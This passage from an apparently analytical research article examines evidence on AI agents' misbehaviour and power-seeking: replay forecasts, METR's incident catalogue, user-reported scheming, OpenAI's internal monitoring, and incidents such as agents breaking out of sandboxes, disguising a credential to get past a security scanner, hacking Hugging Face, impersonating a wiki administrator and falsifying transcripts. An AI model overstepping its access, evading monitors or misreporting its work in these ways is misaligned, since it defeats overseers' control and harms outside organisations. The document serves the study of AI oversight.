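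Williams and colleagues used three measures to check whether replays look like tests to GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and classified it as real use or a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and another searched for metagaming.

| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
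|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

For each traditional test, including two not in the table, the classifier recognised between 98.9 and 100 per cent of transcripts as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

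The classifier's score measures how well GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, which is very different from how often it mentions one while working. The 26.80 per cent figure for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, in which the model mentioned an alignment test in 43.68 per cent of runs. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests it never mentioned one, although the classifier recognised nearly every run of those tests too.

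Replays appear to remove most of the clues that give ordinary tests away. But in the comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, so the results could not show whether a new model would notice that a different model had written the previous replies. The figures are also averages over ordinary chats, and an agent that comes across a secret password in a real conversation might mistake the conversation for a test.

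### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release. After the release, they improved their method and registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates. They analysed the earlier models retrospectively, using data they already had.

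The researchers compared the replay forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual method, which uses a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They could make this comparison only for disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Over three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the usual method in 7. With smaller changes included, replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual method in 16.

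The simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 was harder to beat. Replays gave better forecasts for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays came closer in 8. But a developer does not know before the release which rates will change. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

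| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Reasoning that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

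In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, a much larger error than assuming no change would have produced. Williams and colleagues trace this and most of the other large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. When they compared replays of different conversations within the same system, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. If they are right, better engineering could remove the largest errors.

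OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages would be 15 or about 7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and real rates, on a logarithmic scale over three releases. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others and mostly stay that way. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates have one of 0.87.

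### What the replays leave out

None of the 20 categories is power-seeking. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as help with violence or encouragement of delusions. Eight involve dishonesty or poor work, and the last is a statement in the model's reasoning that it is in an evaluation. A model that misreports a tool's result has deceived its user, but it has not gained access, resources or freedom from shutdown. The study shows that replays can forecast some kinds of misbehaviour, but it provides no forecast of power-seeking.

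The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour could in principle have found it, but turned up nothing new in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. Williams and colleagues calculate that the audit should have caught any new kind that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming it never misses one that appears ten or more times in the sample. Their evidence for that assumption is limited. They show that the audit would have discovered calculator hacking, but that behaviour was fairly common when it first appeared in GPT-5.1.

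These conversations are also unlikely to show much power-seeking. The sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API that firms use to connect models to their own software. It also excluded OpenAI's employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A user who asks ChatGPT for a recipe doesn't give it access to a server it could take over. An agent that handles a firm's accounts does have such access, but it would probably run through one of the excluded products.

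Replaying an agent's work is also harder than replaying a chat. If the new model runs a command that the old one didn't, the test has to supply a response. Giving an unreleased model the real tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to networks. A GPT-5.4 judge was shown a real session and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6 per cent of the time, but once the simulator had all these resources, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

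This makes replay promising for agents, but the simulator has the least information when the new model departs furthest from what the old one did. If the accounts agent tries an administrator's password that no earlier agent tried, the simulator has to guess whether it works and what it gives access to. Old conversations also can't include tools that didn't exist at the time. A firm that lets its new agent create user accounts for the first time will learn little about how the agent uses that power from sessions in which no agent had it.

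Replaying a single chat reply also gives a model little room to pursue a plan. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting misbehaviour that a grader can recognise in one reply. To find long-term power-seeking, a tester might need to see whether an agent returns to an account a week after creating it.

The graders for dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour also read the model's reasoning. A grader can see from an agent's commands that it took a password, but may need the reasoning to tell whether the agent meant to keep it after the job. If future models reason less openly, or learn to hide their intentions, graders will miss some misbehaviour and the forecasts will undercount it.

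Outside researchers can't see private conversations or, usually, a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, so outsiders can at least make rough estimates for ordinary chat.

### Rare events and the rule of three

Replays are least informative about rare events. The rule of three, by which finding no case in *n* random conversations still allows a rate of about 3/*n*, follows from a short calculation. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no case in *n* of them is (1 − p)^n. The limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate for which this chance is 5 per cent:

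(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a tester replays 1 million conversations and finds no power-seeking, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million. Over a billion conversations, that would be 3,000 cases.

An event that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test that replays 1 million. The chance of not seeing it is about 90 per cent, and a tester would need about 30 million replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

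False alarms can make power-seeking look more common than it is. Suppose a model seeks power in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and the grader catches every case but also flags 1 in 10,000 innocent conversations. In 1 million replays, it will flag about 30 real cases and 100 false ones. The measured rate will be more than four times too high unless people check what the grader flags.

Williams and colleagues suggest that testers could look for rare events by choosing riskier conversations and then correcting for that choice. Suppose an agent comes across a usable password in 1 conversation in 100,000, and takes it 1 time in 100. The overall rate is then 1 in 10 million. A million random conversations would contain only about ten with a password, and replaying all ten once would have about a 10 per cent chance of showing a theft. If the tester found those ten conversations and replayed each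 one 300 times, there would be about 30 thefts in 3,000 replays, or 1 per cent. Multiplying that by the 1 in 100,000 chance of coming across a password would recover the true rate with far fewer replays. This works only if the ten conversations are typical of situations with a password, and it measures nothing in situations that the tester didn't think to look for.

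## Records of models in actual use

With a record of real work, nobody has to argue that the situation resembled actual use. But an incident enters the record only if somebody notices it and reports it. The number of cases that outsiders hear about is therefore:

reported cases = sessions × rate per session × share noticed × share reported

At a hypothetical firm, an agent tries the administrator's password about 30 times a year. If the staff notice a third of these attempts and publicly mention a tenth of those they notice, outsiders hear of one case. They would also hear of one case if the agent tried only once and the staff noticed and mentioned it publicly. Most published records give only the number of cases made public.

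### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which AI agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR started the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report* and adds cases as it finds them. The first 44 came from three sources.

| Source | Cases | How METR got them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's capability tests | 18 | It chose the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating |
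| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for incidents described in enough detail |
| AI companies | 2 | Companies in the risk assessment shared them anonymously |

METR left out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, so the catalogue contains nothing like the blackmail scenario. METR believes most of the cases from public documents happened in real use. Since 18 cases came from tests, at most 26 of the 44 can have happened during real use.

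The catalogue can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour, because nobody knows how many sessions METR's sources covered in total. The sources also differ greatly in how much they disclose. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about Mythos Preview, and the other 3 come from one OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects how fully Anthropic describes its models' misbehaviour more than how often they misbehave. Ranking developers by their number of entries would therefore penalise those that disclose the most.

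METR scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. METR does not count power-seeking separately. Overreach includes power-seeking, such as using resources the agent was not supposed to have, but also rule-breaking that gains the agent nothing.

Agents both overreached and deceived in 25 of the cases, and in 5 they took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. These findings are encouraging, but they partly follow from how METR built the catalogue, since an agent that had erased the evidence would have left no incident to document. METR accepts that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

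### Why the agents overreached

Drawing partly on these cases, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some egregious, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

This is probably the most direct published answer to whether deployed models seek power, and it differs between the two senses of the term. Agents do overreach to finish tasks, but METR had seen no "egregious" attempt at anything longer-term. However, if the accounts agent created a spare administrator account and never used it, this might not count as egregious, even if the agent intended the account to outlast the job.

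The finding is also about agents in general. METR says it tried not to invite safety comparisons between companies, so a firm that has bought a particular model can't learn from the report whether that model overreaches more or less than others.

METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Its *Progress Report* does not explain why, but the choice would be justified because such results are affected by how the scenario is designed and whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. METR could also draw on companies' own accounts of how agents had behaved in actual use.

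Relying on incidents has a disadvantage too. The catalogue can't show whether agents overreach because a task is difficult or because they spend longer on it. Hard tasks are usually long, and a long task gives an agent more chances to overreach. In the *SysAdmin* experiment, agents sought power more often in tasks that took more steps. An experiment could separate difficulty from length by holding one constant and changing the other, but nobody varied the conditions in the catalogued incidents.

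### Incidents that users post online

Another way to learn about actual use is to collect what users say about it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, did this with posts on X, the social network, from October 2025 to March 2026. They looked for posts that contained a screenshot or a link to a conversation with an AI, and narrowed them down in stages:

1. A keyword search found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with a sign of misbehaviour or alarm, and had an image or a link.
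2. A cheap AI model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how strongly it showed scheming or related behaviour, and 895 posts scored at least 5.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The researchers call these incidents "scheming-related" because they also count behaviour that is not covert, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score. The only one to score 8 was the case of the agent that attacked a software maintainer in a blog post after he rejected its code, and none scored 9.

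Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not say how many of the incidents were power-seeking. They give six examples, including these:

- An agent was setting up a demonstration account and gave it a paid subscription by writing directly to the live database.
- A Gemini agent changed its own permissions so that it could write to files it was only supposed to read.
- OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then got around the restriction and wrote a file.
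- After its operator revoked its access to the chat service Discord, an agent took over another agent's account and carried on posting.

If the screenshots are genuine, these cases show that some deployed models have sought power at least once. In most of them, the model seems to have done so only to complete its task. The Discord case is less clear, because the agent continued an activity its operator had ended. In another of the six, an agent allegedly recommended a design that kept it at the centre of a system, and later described this to the user as a "control bias". That sounds like a desire for lasting influence, but the evidence is the model's own explanation, given after the user confronted it, and models often agree with what a user suggests.

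### Why 698 incidents are not a prevalence

The 183,420 posts are ones that an AI model flagged as suspicious, not a sample of conversations, so dividing 698 by 183,420 does not show that models scheme in 0.4 per cent of conversations. Calculating a rate would require the total number of sessions in which an agent could have misbehaved, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot supply.

The count drawn from posts on X could be too high or too low. Many users never post about an incident, and companies often forbid their staff to share transcripts. Many X users work in technology, so coding agents are probably over-represented. Dramatic incidents also attract many more posts than dull ones. One incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails despite orders to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, while an agent that quietly gave itself an extra permission might attract none.

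False alarms raise the count. Claude's scores agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other's, but the researchers checked this on only 52 posts, selected to include examples of each behaviour. If Claude wrongly accepted 1 in 500 of the posts it read, about 370 of the 895 reports would be false, and a check on 52 posts would probably not reveal an error that rare. Screenshots are also easy to fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder may simply have misunderstood its user.

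The increase over time is more informative than the total, because many of these errors stay roughly constant from month to month. The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, or 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3. More discussion of scheming therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

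The rise in recorded incidents could still have happened without any model becoming more inclined to misbehave. Suppose people ran three times as many agent sessions in the last month as in the first, and the share of incidents they posted with a usable screenshot rose from 3 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. The count would then rise fivefold even if incidents were no more frequent per session. Several new agent products came out during the period, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework that features in some of the best-known incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and changes in models' propensity to misbehave could each have contributed.

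### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

A company that monitors its own agents can count the sessions as well as the incidents. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. An AI model reads each agent's commands, their results and the agent's written reasoning, and passes serious cases to people for review. OpenAI said that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal coding traffic escaped the monitor.

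Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of everything an agent saw and did during a run), according to IT Brief UK. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI staff trying to provoke misbehaviour.

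If "tens of millions" means 20 million, there was at most one moderate alert for every 20,000 trajectories. By the rule of three, finding no case of the most serious kind would put its rate below about 3 in 20 million, if the monitor never misses one. No test could supply figures nearly this strong. But the alerts are graded by severity, and power-seeking is not counted separately. A moderate alert might concern an agent that tried to upload files to the public internet, or one that disguised its commands to hide them from a monitor.

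The main uncertainty is how many cases the monitor misses. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This shows that it catches what employees notice, but they were using the agents for work, not looking for scheming. A monitor that caught every clumsy incident but only a tenth of the well-hidden ones would still flag everything employees reported, because they would report only the clumsy ones.

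OpenAI said at the time that it had seen no sign of motives beyond the original task, such as self-preservation. Its evidence showed agents too eager to get around restrictions when a user wanted something done, which is consistent with METR's finding.

### The model whose internal use OpenAI paused

A few months later, OpenAI had to stop its staff from using one of its own models, which was designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

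In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on the website. In another, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential and wrote openly that it was doing so to get past the scanner. Both are examples of task-bound power-seeking, since the model took access that OpenAI had withheld to do what it believed was its job. However, the first happened during an internal evaluation, not ordinary work.

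OpenAI says its tests before deployment had not captured this kind of behaviour. It paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that evaluates a whole run instead of one action at a time. It then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use.

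OpenAI does not say how many sessions or incidents there were. Even if it did, a rate per session would be hard to compare with that of earlier models, because these sessions were much longer. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out in any given hour will do so in 0.1 per cent of one-hour jobs but in about 15 per cent of jobs that last a week. For long-running agents, incidents per hour of work would be a better measure than incidents per session.

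To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines. It tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees, and OpenAI could see no good reason for this. The attempt did little harm, but it is harder than the other missed cases to explain as a way of finishing a task. Because severity ratings measure damage, the most informative evidence about motive can receive a low rating.

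In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator thezvi reads the episode as an early form of instrumental convergence in the service of assigned tasks, which seems fair. If so, better monitoring alone will become less adequate as models get better at evading it. This is thezvi's main complaint about OpenAI's response.

### Real actions during capability tests

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests but affected real organisations. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when several hundred of them gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could pass. Many had been given tasks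 that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark.

The agents entered real systems that belonged to another company, and nobody had told them to. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss the incident as a model completing a story set in a fictional office. It shows propensity as well as capability, because the agents chose to go beyond their task.

But it is not evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary work such as processing invoices, which involves none of the conditions these agents ran under. They had been told to hack something, and some had no legitimate way to succeed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they also ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. Some could do far more reasoning on a problem than OpenAI's customers can pay for.

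The number of agents involved also can't be used to estimate a propensity. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack. Agents recruited and encouraged each other, so the 700 decisions to join were not independent. As in Vaid's networks of cheating agents, one agent's choice changed the situation that the next one faced. If the first few had never made contact, the attack might not have happened.

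AISI reported a similar incident in August 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code. AISI concluded that the agents did this to complete the task. It saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

Nine of those ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the same permissive conditions, Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21 per cent of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3 per cent of its 35. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent think it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. Other agents overstepped even though they had all they needed to solve it properly, so the mistake does not explain every case.

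Outside experts drew different conclusions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, replied in effect that the agents had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes, and that developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent this but still can't. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to apply the 21 per cent figure to other kinds of work. But it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since nobody had asked the agents to deceive a volunteer. Hobbhahn's point suggests that the tendency is widespread among advanced models, but doesn't show how often it appears in work unrelated to hacking.

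### The records compared under both senses

The table sets out what each record contains under the two senses of power-seeking.

| Record | Known number of sessions | Task-bound | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's catalogue and finding on motive | None | Yes, but not counted separately | No egregious case known outside artificial scenarios |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | None | Yes, in published examples | No clear case |
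| OpenAI's coding monitor | Tens of millions | Yes, agents got around restrictions | None found |
| OpenAI's paused model | None | Yes | None reported, but one unexplained attempt to reach other machines |
| Hugging Face incident | Tens of thousands of agents, all in a test | Yes | Not shown |
| AISI's exercise | 122 runs, all in a test | Yes | Not shown |

All six records contain task-bound power-seeking, even though different people compiled them by different methods. The records are not fully independent, since several rely on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose. But the behaviour appears in both users' screenshots and companies' own reports, which are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. The records do not show how common the behaviour is. OpenAI's monitor comes closest to measuring this, and its figures suggest that alerts of even moderate severity were rare in OpenAI staff's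 coding work in early 2026.

The evidence for long-term power-seeking is much weaker, and a few cases are hard to classify. In AISI's exercise, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. This access outlasted the agent's run, but its purpose was still to solve the same challenge. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents gathered information for the group by running experiments that could have ruined their own scores. An agent trying only to pass its own test would have had little reason to do this. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless attribute the work to a shared objective of passing the benchmark, and they do not report that agents sought the access for any other purpose.

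An aim can extend past one agent's task without being a plan to hold power indefinitely. Readers often can't tell the two apart from a record of the agent's actions alone, particularly if the run ends soon afterwards.

### How much the absence of long-term cases shows

Finding no clear case is more reassuring the more likely it is that someone would have noticed one. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model has been trying to gain long-term power in actual use. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if monitoring would have exposed the behaviour 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 8 per cent if monitoring would have exposed it 20 per cent of the time. A clean record is hardly any evidence that a model isn't waiting for a better opportunity to seek power, because a model that was waiting would not yet have done anything to detect.

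Some evidence suggests that current detection methods would work on a model that tried to gain power. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. METR also found that agents were weak at stealth. A large and lasting attempt to gain power would involve many actions, any of which could be detected.

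Monitoring has nevertheless failed in several ways. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not learn that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems until about a week later. In March, OpenAI had described near-complete monitoring of its coding agents, but this did not mean that it was watching its tests as closely. When METR placed a researcher inside Anthropic to attack the company's monitors, the researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, mentions that some of the jobs Anthropic ran on cloud computers were not monitored at all. METR notes, however, that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. An AI agent that has to plan in writing would therefore be easier to catch than a person who can plan in private.

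A later exercise at OpenAI also uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Hobbhahn recounts telling the US Senate in September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

Agents have also begun to tamper with the records. METR's catalogue contained no case in which an agent had effectively erased evidence, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the investigators noticed the falsifications. Even so, a reviewer can no longer assume that a transcript is an accurate account of what an agent did. The investigators spent only six days at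 OpenAI, lacked data on a small part of the agents' activity, and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Companies also may not publish what they find. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report discussed in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Many of these may be trivial or come from tests, but there are so many more than the 44 in METR's catalogue that we can't assume the public cases are typical.

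The lack of evidence is therefore more reassuring about some kinds of power-seeking than others. If an agent had built a large rogue deployment and kept it running for months, somebody would probably have noticed the computing bills. But if an agent created a spare account during an ordinary job and never used it, the account would look like untidy work, and few companies would investigate it, let alone publish what they found.

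Better records also would not settle why an agent acted as it did. To find out, METR has proposed, among other things, retraining a model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If agents stopped taking passwords once developers removed the training tasks that had rewarded it, a learned habit would explain the behaviour better than a plan. Only the developer has the data and computers to run this experiment on a leading model, so outside investigators would need its cooperation.
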